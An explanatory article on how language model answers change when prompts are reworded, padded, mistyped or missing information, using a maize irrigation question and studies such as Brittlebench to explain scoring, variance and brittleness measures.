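# How language model reasoning holds up when prompts are reworded or context is incomplete

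## What a model answers from, and what robustness requires

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes a passage, computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the end and starts again. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated advisers all run on this loop. The output depends on the passage and on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. Users rarely change the parameters, but they constantly change the passage, often without noticing. They phrase a question differently from one day to the next, leave out a fact they take for granted, or mistype a number. A model is robust, in the sense used here, if such changes affect its answers as much as they should, which can be not at all or a great deal.

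### From text to answer

Each piece of text, called a token, is either a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. One widely used method splits "highest" into "high" and "est", an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

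Something then has to choose. Always taking the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding, tends to produce generic and repetitive prose, so most systems sample instead: they draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature (τ) governs how random the draw is, by dividing every score u before the conversion:

p(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

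At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. The probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and reaches 0.95 at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy selection, which always picks the most probable option.

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples, documents and the question. Users often see only part of it, because developers put their own standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. The context is the information available when the model answers, which also includes earlier turns of the conversation and tool results. It grows as the model writes, because each new token becomes part of the context for the next one. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so what the model learns from examples in the prompt (in-context learning) lasts only while those examples stay in the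 context.

The tokens a model writes become part of its context, so it can work through a problem in writing. Reasoning text that comes before the final answer is called chain of thought, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Mistakes also stay in the context, so if the second line contains a wrong subtraction, the model uses it when writing the third.

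An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a web search, a database or a pump controller. Van Duijn and colleagues define it as a model plus a harness, the software that builds each prompt, runs the tools and tracks the state of the task. At each step the model has only the context the harness has assembled, so a soil reading the user typed an hour ago has no direct effect if the harness has since removed it.

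### A farmer's question

Suppose a farmer asks when to irrigate maize. This is a realistic question, since the weekly maize advisories in *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) recommend actions, such as not irrigating this week, and give reasons based on recent rain and soil moisture. It is also a convenient example because a few lines of arithmetic give the answer.

The arithmetic is the checkbook method, which Scherer and Steele (2024), in *Irrigation Scheduling by the Checkbook Method*, explain by comparing the soil to a bank account. Rain and irrigation are deposits and the crop makes withdrawals. The deficit is the amount of water that would fill the root zone back up, and a common rule is to irrigate before the deficit exceeds half of what the soil can hold for the plants. Clemson University's *Irrigation Scheduling Methods* gives the daily balance as an equation, which in terms of the deficit reads:

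deficit today = deficit yesterday + crop use − rain − irrigation

with a floor of zero, since full soil cannot store more. Here is the farmer's full request. The figures are invented but sit within the ranges that Scherer and Steele list for these soils and for maize at its peak water use.

> I grow maize in two fields. The east field is sandy loam and holds 120 mm of usable water in the root zone; the west field is loamy sand and holds 80 mm. On Monday morning both were 40 mm short of full. Later that day we had 20 mm of rain. The crop uses about 7 mm a day and the forecast shows no more rain. I irrigate before half the usable water is gone. On which day should I next irrigate the east field?

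Half of 120 mm is 60 mm. Monday's rain cuts the deficit from 40 to 20 mm. The crop then adds 7 mm a day, so the deficit reaches 27 mm by Monday night, 34 on Tuesday, 41 on Wednesday, 48 on Thursday and 55 by Friday night. Saturday would take it to 62, past 60. The answer is therefore Saturday, assuming the farmer can water the whole field in a day. A centre pivot, the long sprinkler arm that circles a field, may need three or more.

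Now the same request, reworded:

> Which day is the east field next due for irrigation? Both my fields are in maize. East is a sandy loam that can hold 120 mm of usable water in the root zone, and west is a loamy sand that can hold 80 mm. On Monday morning each was 40 mm short of full, then 20 mm of rain fell that day. No more rain is forecast, and the crop uses about 7 mm a day. My rule is to water before half the usable water is gone.

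Three further versions keep the original wording and alter one thing each.

| Change to the original request | What follows from the text | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence about Monday morning's soil moisture is missing | No single day | Asks for the reading, states an assumption, or answers conditionally |
| The last sentence asks about "the field" | Saturday for the east field, Wednesday for the west | Asks which field, or gives both days |
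| The rain figure is 2 mm instead of 20 mm | Thursday | Shows the rain figure behind the answer, so that the farmer can catch the slip |

### Staying the same, and changing when it should

The rewording is a meaning-preserving change because it alters neither the correct answer nor the information needed to reach it, so the answer should still be Saturday. A model's prompt sensitivity is how much its answers or scores vary under meaning-preserving changes.

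The number of words changed in a prompt is a poor guide to whether its meaning has changed. The rewording alters almost every sentence of the farmer's request but leaves the answer the same, while replacing "east" with "west" in the final sentence changes the answer by three days. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) illustrates this with two requests about domestic cats, one asking about their hunting behaviour and the other about their sleeping behaviour. A change of emphasis can also change the meaning. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as a control on how the model interprets an input and which parts of it count. On that view, "Is my maize about to run dry?" is a different question from "On which day should I irrigate?", even with identical figures attached, and a model that answers the first more cautiously has not failed a test of stability.

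If the soil reading is removed, the requirement reverses. The request now has a missing premise, a fact the question needs in order to have a unique answer. If the east field was 60 mm short on Monday morning, the irrigation day is Wednesday. If it was 20 mm short or less, the rain filled the soil and the farmer can wait until Tuesday of the following week. A model that still replies "Saturday" without comment has filled in a number, presumably one typical of its training data, and the farmer can't tell that it did.

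"The field" is a case of underspecification, in which a request omits something needed to carry it out as intended or states it ambiguously. Here the text gives all the figures but doesn't make clear which set applies.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, argues that a model's answer should not change when a problem is paraphrased or reformatted, or when typing errors, irrelevant sentences, padding or contradictory instructions are added. If a change makes the question unanswerable, the model should refuse or flag the problem. For a farmer, a bare refusal is the least useful of the acceptable replies. Asking a question ("How dry was the soil on Monday?") works if the farmer is there to answer it. A conditional answer suits a case with few possibilities, like the two fields, and stating an assumption openly lets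 the farmer correct it. The choice matters more for an agent, because a silent guess about "the field" can lead it to water the wrong crop. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI instructs the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate.

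A model can meet one requirement and fail the other. A model that recommends Saturday to every maize grower will give the same answer however the prompt is worded, but it will also give that answer when the soil reading is missing. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) raises the same problem for moral sensitivity, where a model that produced generic, template-like text would score as perfectly invariant but show no sensitivity at all. Conversely, a model can reliably ask for a missing reading but, when it has the reading, recommend Saturday in response to one phrasing and Friday in response to another.

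When information is removed, a change in the answer is not enough to show that the model is robust. A model whose answers change under every edit will also change its answer when the soil reading is removed, and a careless tester could count that as a response to the missing information. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) addresses this by using the ratio between two sensitivities, one to the removal of evidence and one to harmless edits such as paraphrased questions. For advice, testers also need to check the content of the reply. Moving from Saturday to Friday because the soil reading is missing is a useless change. A clarifying question in reply to the complete request is also useless, because the request already contains everything the answer needs.

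The false rainfall figure doesn't fit neatly under either requirement. The request is complete and has one answer, and a model that answers Thursday has reasoned correctly from what it received, since nothing in the text could reveal the mistake. If the farmer had typed 200 mm, the figure would have exceeded what the root zone can hold, and a good response would have questioned it. So a model can fairly be expected to question an error only when the error conflicts with the rest of the context or with general knowledge.

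### Random variation and stable error

Variation between repeated runs of a single prompt is easy to confuse with prompt sensitivity. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering "Saturday", whatever the wording. If the original and the rewording are each run once, the chance that exactly one of them produces "Saturday" is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, even though the wording has no effect. Separating the two requires running each wording several times and comparing how often each answer appears. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, has separate modes for sending an identical prompt three to twenty times and for varying the phrasing.

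Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness from a model's answers, but a little variation remains. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can alter the last digits of a sum, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to this. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the arithmetic. Other people's traffic can therefore change one user's answer. *M-GATE* (2026) describes the leftover variation as confined to the few items where two options are nearly tied. Reasoning models are more exposed, because a tiny difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. With some models, the temperature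 can't be used to reduce randomness at all. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes documentation from the Chinese developer DeepSeek stating that the setting has no effect on its reasoning model.

Temperature 0 can also exaggerate the effect of a rewording. If the next token is "Saturday" with probability 0.51 and "Friday" with probability 0.49, greedy decoding prints "Saturday" every time. A rewording that moves two percentage points from "Saturday" to "Friday" makes it print "Friday" every time, so a very small change in probability looks like a complete reversal.

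Prompt sensitivity also needs to be distinguished from stable error. A model that always fails to subtract the rain starts from a deficit of 40 mm, calculates that the deficit passes 60 mm on Wednesday, and answers Wednesday to every phrasing in every run. Its prompt sensitivity is zero, and the error adds nothing to a brittleness score, which counts only the share of the variance in correctness that comes from prompt variants. Wednesday is also the right day for the west field, so the answer alone does not show which mistake the model made. *GYROval* (2026) makes the general point that reproducible outputs do not guarantee that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Finding a stable error requires a reference from outside the model, such as the hand calculation above or, for harder cases, a crop simulator.

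With any of these faults, the farmer gets a confident answer naming a day of the week, which may be too late or too early. Watering too late stresses the crop and reduces its yield. In the version with 2 mm of rain, the farmer would water too early, applying the calculated 59 mm on Thursday morning when the soil has room for 41 mm. The surplus 18 mm would run off or drain below the roots, and Scherer and Steele warn that water applied beyond the deficit leaches nutrients out of the roots' reach.

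If a developer tests a model by asking it once to do something dangerous and it refuses, the developer has learned only how the model responded to that wording in that run. If the next version complies, the cause could be the new training, a slightly different prompt, or random variation in sampling.

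## How a change of wording changes an answer

The farmer's request and its rewording contain the same facts, and most readers would hardly notice the difference. But a language model receives two different sequences of tokens, so its intermediate results differ from the start. Whether its answer also differs depends on how much of that difference reaches the final scores, and on how close together those scores were with the original wording.

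### From tokens to scores

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and at each layer a mechanism called attention passes information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at the last position comes to reflect the whole prompt. The revised vectors are the model's hidden states. At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the last hidden state, h, by a vector w for each token in its vocabulary, which gives that token's score. If "Saturday" and "Friday" are the leading candidates, the gap between them is

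score(Saturday) − score(Friday) = (w_Saturday − w_Friday) · h

A rewording that changes the hidden state h by Δh changes the gap between the Saturday and Friday scores by (w_Saturday − w_Friday) · Δh. The hidden state can therefore change a lot without affecting the choice, for example if the change raises both scores equally.

Suppose "Saturday" scores 2.0, "Friday" scores 1.8 and all other tokens have negligible probability. Softmax gives "Saturday" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or about 0.55. If a rewording shifts the gap by 0.3 in favour of "Friday", "Saturday" then scores 0.1 lower than "Friday". The table compares this case with two wider gaps.

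| Gap before | Gap after a shift of 0.3 | Probability of "Saturday" | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.55 → 0.475 | Changes to Friday |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.73 → 0.67 | Stays Saturday |
| 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.95 → 0.94 | Stays Saturday |

The probabilities also move less when the gap is wide. For two candidates, a small shift in the gap changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times the shift. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Fu (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, observed the same pattern when the same prompt was run repeatedly. The variation between runs was significant for token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1.

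Near-ties between words are common enough in practice that the rounding errors described earlier can change which word a model picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model put "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91% in one run, while in another run with the same prompt "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between their scores had moved by only about 0.12. Removing a word from the text can shift the gap further. In an example from *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a model's most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%, ahead of "significant" at 12.1%. When the researchers deleted an "and" from the preceding text, "complete" fell to 8.5% and "significant" took the lead. The gap between their scores, originally 0.17, had shifted by 0.53.

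A chain of thought can begin in several ways and still arrive at Saturday, but a flip between "know" and "have" matters if the new word leads into a different calculation. Jiang and colleagues looked at how often that happens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each problem, they took the most influential prompt word among those the model had classed as irrelevant, blanked out that word's direct contribution and had the model answer again. With the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3.5, 23% of the final answers changed, more for the better than for the worse. Blanking a word internally differs somewhat from rewording the prompt, and an arbitrary small edit would presumably have less effect, since the researchers picked the words for their influence.

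Asking a model which words in a prompt mattered is a poor way to find out. Jiang and colleagues collected words whose removal changed the next word the model predicted, then asked the same model whether removing those words would change its prediction. Across four models and three benchmarks, the models wrongly answered no for between 10.7% and 79.7% of these words.

### Liu and Chu's bound

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put the path from hidden state to answer into mathematical form. They treat a model as a smooth function that takes a hidden state h and returns log π(y), the logarithm of the probability of some next token y, usually the letter of the correct option. Let h₀ be the state for the original prompt, h₁ the state for a reworded one, and Δh the difference. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function near h₀ with a straight-line approximation:

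log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh

The gradient, ∇log π, records how quickly the log probability changes as each number in h changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

Two prompts will therefore give nearly the same probability if their hidden states, h₀ and h₁, are nearly identical, or if the output barely changes with the hidden state. The inequality depends on the approximation, which is reliable only when h₀ and h₁ are close. Liu and Chu assume they are close because the prompts mean the same thing.

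Liu and Chu measured the two factors in eleven models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, with each question put into 12 equivalent templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. Within each model family, a higher average bound went with a higher score on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to rewording because they push equivalent prompts apart, in contrast to an image classifier, whose layers mostly move images of the same class closer together.

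That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, but a distance of 70 is possible only between unscaled vectors. Hidden states in language models generally get longer from layer to layer, so the raw distance between two of them can grow even as their directions become more similar. A distance of 70 is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that the states are close. Finally, a high upper bound shows only that the answer could change a lot.

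They also tested the role of the hidden state directly. While a model processed one prompt, they replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, then let the remaining layers run. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability between two equivalent prompts was 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers cut the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73. This is good evidence that the hidden states carry the difference between the prompts. It is less informative about why rewording changes those states, since copying one prompt's state into the other would almost inevitably bring the outputs closer.

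The bound also doesn't predict when an answer will flip, because it covers the probability of a single token and a flip depends on the gap between two. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", which prompts the model for a letter, and others stop after the last option, so part of the factor of 12 may reflect whether the model was about to write a letter at all. A template that makes a letter less likely can lower the scores of A, B, C and D together without changing their order. This may also be part of why Liu and Chu found that in nine of the eleven models, the template explained more of the variation in scores than the question did.

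### Separators and spacing

Some of the largest reported effects come from characters that carry no content. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that show a model several solved examples before the real question. They changed only the character separating the examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols, including the line break. The table gives the best and worst accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

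| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 |

Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models at the top of the ranking by choosing the separator. But each spread is the gap between the best and worst of 30 attempts, so a single bad character can greatly widen it. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so its result with the question mark was about four standard deviations below its average. The effect also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spread for Qwen2.5-7B was only 1.8 points. Su and colleagues say that larger models are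 just as brittle, but the comparison between the two Llama models is mixed. The larger one had a slightly smaller spread on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but a larger spread on a test of common sense, 40 points against 29. Researchers disagree about how much of such spreads comes from the scoring method rather than the model, as the next section explains.

A separator probably matters because it marks where one example ends and the next begins. In ordinary text, a line break often marks such a boundary, while a question mark suggests that an answer should follow. Su and colleagues looked for this effect in a simpler task, returning the value for one key from a list of keys and values in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The attention score for the right key was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. Adding a line that names the separator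 also raised average accuracy on all three benchmarks, which makes sense if the models had been misreading the boundaries.

Researchers knew about this problem by 2023. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, which Su and colleagues cite, Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that formatting alone could change performance by up to 76 points on some tasks. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) used the subtitle of *State of What Art?* to call for testing models with many prompts instead of one. Both papers predate the current generation of models, and the 76 points are a maximum, not a typical effect.

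### Typing errors

A typing error can change how a model divides a word into tokens. A model may have a single token for "irrigate" but read "irrigaet" as several fragments that seldom occur together. Liu and Chu compared three kinds of small edit, each made in up to three places: typing errors, such as swapped or missing letters; surface errors, such as a doubled space or a stray comma; and single-word synonyms. In most of their tests, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest and synonyms moved them least, which they attributed to how each edit disrupts the division into tokens. However, they measured movement in the hidden states, and the gap formula shows that a large movement need not change the answer.

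### Synonyms and sentence structure

Language models are trained to predict text, so they tend to give common phrasing a higher probability than rare phrasing, whether or not it is true. This matters most in tests that score each answer option by how probable its text is. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the options in such tests changed which answers won. Some correct answers lost because the paraphrase removed a short, familiar word, such as "mutualism", that had raised their score. Other correct answers won only after their awkward original wording was replaced. In one case, a small model switched between two options whose scores, −8.2 and −8.1, were so close that almost any rewording could change the result.

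Sentence structure can affect a model's answer independently of vocabulary. If most geography questions in the training data follow one grammatical pattern, a model can learn to treat that pattern as a sign of geography. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

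To test whether models learn to link sentence patterns to types of fact, researchers trained OLMo-2 models on facts about people, places, organisations and creative works, using a different sentence pattern for each type of fact. Replacing words with synonyms made almost no difference, with the 13-billion-parameter model scoring 0.94 on the training wording and 0.93 on the synonyms. Its score fell to 0.40 when the same facts were put into a pattern that belonged to another type. Even replacing words with their opposites left the score at 0.93, as long as the pattern stayed the same. This shows that models can learn such a link, but the training data made the link unusually useful. The sentences stated only that two things were associated, so the pattern was the main clue to whether the answer should be, for example, a country or a genre.

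Shaib and colleagues report similar drops in models they had not trained. When classifying the sentiment of short texts, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with synonym versions of familiar patterns and 0.36 with those of unfamiliar ones. The method weakens this result because they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise, so some drop was likely whatever the cause.

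In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for vocabulary that goes with stable answers. They took 12,000 instructions and used one model to write ten variants of each, a second to answer all 132,000 prompts, and a third to grade the answers from 1 to 100. When instructions used specialist terms such as "algorithm", or explicit directives such as "compare and contrast", the answers tended to get high grades that varied little between variants. This may be because such words leave fewer ways to read the task. In the farmer's case, "use the checkbook method" would rule out other ways of choosing a day.

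The evidence for this is mostly correlational. Specialist terms may be more common in tasks that the model does well. One of the five kinds of rewriting deliberately made the instruction vaguer, so not every variant preserved the meaning. Some of the suggested improvements also change the task. For example, Xie and colleagues turned a request to sort a list into a request for a particular sorting algorithm, which naturally makes the answers more alike. Rewording can also help without narrowing the task. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) reports average gains of about 6% in summarisation, text completion and title generation from having a model rephrase the instructions.

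Many paraphrases have no measurable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a study of dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. The researchers paraphrased 262 prompts and discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges found unfaithful, unnatural or too close to the original. Across four models, they detected no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the dog, or its counterpart, first. Wide gaps between the options' scores could explain this result, but so could flips in both directions that cancelled out, because the study compared overall rates.

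### The order of options

The order of the options can favour an answer in at least two ways. A model may be more inclined to write "A" than "D" whatever the question. And because each token can attend only to earlier text, the model processes the first option without any influence from the later ones. Either effect would act like a small bonus to one option's score, enough to decide a near-tie but not a clear case.

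Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how accuracy changed when the correct answer to every MMLU question was placed at A, then at B, C and D. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, accuracy varied by 15.3 points between the best and worst position, and by 56.9 points once the prompt included five solved examples. Examples can increase the variation if their own correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters. GPT-5.2 varied by 3.6 points without the examples and 2.2 with them. DeepSeek-V4 varied by 8.1 points when it answered directly but by 1.5 when the prompt told it to think step by step. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2 varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

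Order also affects answers to questions without lettered options, even when the model has the facts it needs. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models of 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of things, such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked them for the figures. They phrased each comparison six ways and presented each pair in both orders. The models would have been right considerably more often if they had relied on their own figures. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, for instance, gave more accurate figures than some much larger models but did worse on the comparisons.

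To find out what the models were following instead, Lehmann and colleagues built a set of questions in which each possible cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. Among the surface cues, order of mention had the strongest effect in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position it favoured. Fame had the next strongest effect, and models were 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the better-known item was also the larger. The association between an item's name and words like "longest" had a weaker effect. For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula based on these cues predicted their choices better than the models' own figures did.

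The largest models' answers matched their figures more often, especially when the two figures were far apart. That fits the score-gap account, since a clear difference in length should produce a gap too wide for word order to close. However, Lehmann and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, not their scores. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points but didn't remove the problem. In many of the chains of thought the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce figures to support it.

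## Measuring sensitivity and separating it from scoring errors

Putting a question mark between the solved examples cut GPT-4o's MMLU score by more than half. The model may have picked wrong answers, or it may have picked right ones and written them in a form that the marking software missed. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, but they affect users differently. A farmer who asks when to water a field can still use the answer "Saturday" if it appears in an unexpected place on the screen.

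### Four questions in four wordings

Suppose a tester asks a model four irrigation questions, each in four wordings with the same meaning, and scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right (p) | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
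| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 56% | mean 0.109 |

The simplest measure is the spread of accuracy across wordings. Here the range is 50 percentage points and the standard deviation is 21. A range can grow but not shrink as the tester tries more wordings, so a range from 30 separators is not comparable with one from four paraphrases. The worst case, 25% accuracy under wording 4, matters to a developer who can't control how users phrase things, while someone choosing between models may care more about the average. *State of What Art?*, a 2024 paper that called for testing with many prompts, also argued that different uses need different measures.

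Both measures can miss a great deal. A second model could answer the four questions with the patterns 1010, 0101, 1100 and 0011. Its accuracy would be 50% in every wording, so its spread would be zero. Yet it would answer no question correctly in all four wordings, and a farmer with a single question would get the right or wrong day depending on the phrasing. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that detects this. For each question, it calculates the share of wording pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. In the table, that share is three of six for question B, four of six for C and zero for A and D, an average of 0.29. For the second model, the average is 0.67.

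A variance decomposition uses the same information but also takes account of how much the questions differ in difficulty. It rests on a standard rule of probability, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses to separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, apply the rule to wordings. With Y standing for correctness,

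Var(Y) = variance, between questions, of the share right + average, over questions, of the variance within each question

In the table, 9 of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or 0.246. The variance within a question is p(1 − p), which averages 0.109 over the four questions. The remaining 0.137 comes from some questions being harder than others. The brittleness score is the within-question share of the total variance, 0.109 / 0.246, or 0.44. For the second model, the four questions are equally hard, so all the variation comes from the wording and the brittleness score is 1.

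The brittleness score is the share of total variance that comes from rewording, so it means little without the model's accuracy. A model that always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other two right in half the wordings scores 0.51, because its total variance is tiny and just over half of it comes from the wordings. A weaker model that is always right on 50 questions, always wrong on 40 and right half the time on the last 10 scores only 0.10, even though rewording affects its answers to five times as many questions.

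Benchmarks often serve to rank models, so testers also check whether the order of the models survives a rewording. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For K models,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's ranks under two wordings. Identical orders give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ to 0.8. Models that are half a point apart swap places easily, so a low correlation may reflect how similar the models are as much as how sensitive they are.

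### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues took eight existing benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice, and altered the questions in 15 ways. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 from OpenAI and six open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 4 to 70 billion parameters. To check that the changes preserved the meaning, they had a language model review 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest kinds of edit, and it found five that had lost something essential.

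The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the October 2026 version of the results. Romanou and colleagues report the worst variant in each group. The averages over all variants in a group can be calculated from their more detailed figures.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5, worst | Claude Opus 4.5, average | GPT-5, worst | GPT-5, average |
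|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level: typing errors, missing small words, stray spaces, split or merged words | 6.49 | 3.2 | 9.32 | 5.5 |
| Padding: quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the text | 1.87 | −0.2 | 0.77 | 0.0 |
| Added text: a persona, an emotional appeal, an explanation | 1.56 | 1.0 | 4.75 | 4.3 |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 0.1 | 5.66 | 5.0 |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy, and padding with spaces or line breaks slightly raised it. Word-level damage lowered it more, but the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typing error, which is far messier than a hurried message from a farmer. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points under that setting, which one could fairly call robust. The figures are also uncertain because they average over only six benchmarks. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing runs from 0.7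 to 12.4 points.

GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points from nearly every change to the text itself, including some as slight as adding a space around each punctuation mark, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2 points. GPT-5 lost more from typing errors and missing small words, and almost nothing from padding. Similar losses from such different edits suggest a common cause. One possible cause is the minimal reasoning setting that Romanou and colleagues used for GPT-5, which may leave too little room to work through an unfamiliar text. Another is the scoring software, which read the answer only from inside a special tag and would presumably have marked a reply without that tag as wrong.

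Padding did far more harm to some open-weight models. Putting five quotation marks at each end of the text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points and Qwen3-8B's by 16.5. Qwen3-8B fell from 78.5% to 62.0%, below the smaller Qwen3-4B, which fell from 75.7% to 68.5%. Among the six open-weight models, a single type of change to the text altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two neighbouring models counts as an altered ranking, though it leaves a correlation of 0.94 with the original. Spaces around punctuation barely changed the order, with an average correlation of 0.91, while line breaks around the text changed it considerably, with an average of 0.63.

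The brittleness scores were about a half for most of the open-weight models and somewhat over a quarter for the two commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, changes to the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have roughly the same knowledge of the material in those two benchmarks, so their accuracy differs less and wording accounts for a larger share of the variance. The brittleness scores also depend on the edits, so a harsher set of typing errors would raise every score even if the models stayed the same.

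Drops in accuracy on two further benchmarks are also hard to interpret. On HumanEval, which tests whether models can write short computer programs, word-level edits cut the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model had copied the edits into its code, such as "numbe r" for "number", so programs failed their tests although their logic was sound. Exact spelling matters in code, so these edits did change the task in a way. On the maths problems of GSM8K, padding cut the same model's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5%, which Romanou and colleagues interpret as unstable reasoning. But 65% is low for a model of that size on grade-school maths, and the scoring may have missed correct answers even without the padding.

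Reasoning in writing could help a model handle a garbled question by letting it restate the question before answering. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with three of the most harmful word-level edits. Without a chain of thought, accuracy fell 2.79 points, from 92.00% to 89.21%. With one, it fell 2.38 points, from 93.02% to 90.64%. The difference between the two drops is statistically reliable but very small. Another model, acting as judge, also rated the reasoning slightly lower in quality when the question was damaged, which may explain why the benefit was limited.

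These drops are about half the average drop of 5.1 points that the same three edits caused in the main results, for at least two possible reasons. The chain-of-thought analysis pools all questions, so large benchmarks such as MMLU dominate it. It also leaves out questions for which the software could not extract an answer. If damaged prompts lead to more unreadable answers, some of the larger drop in the main results comes from scoring errors.

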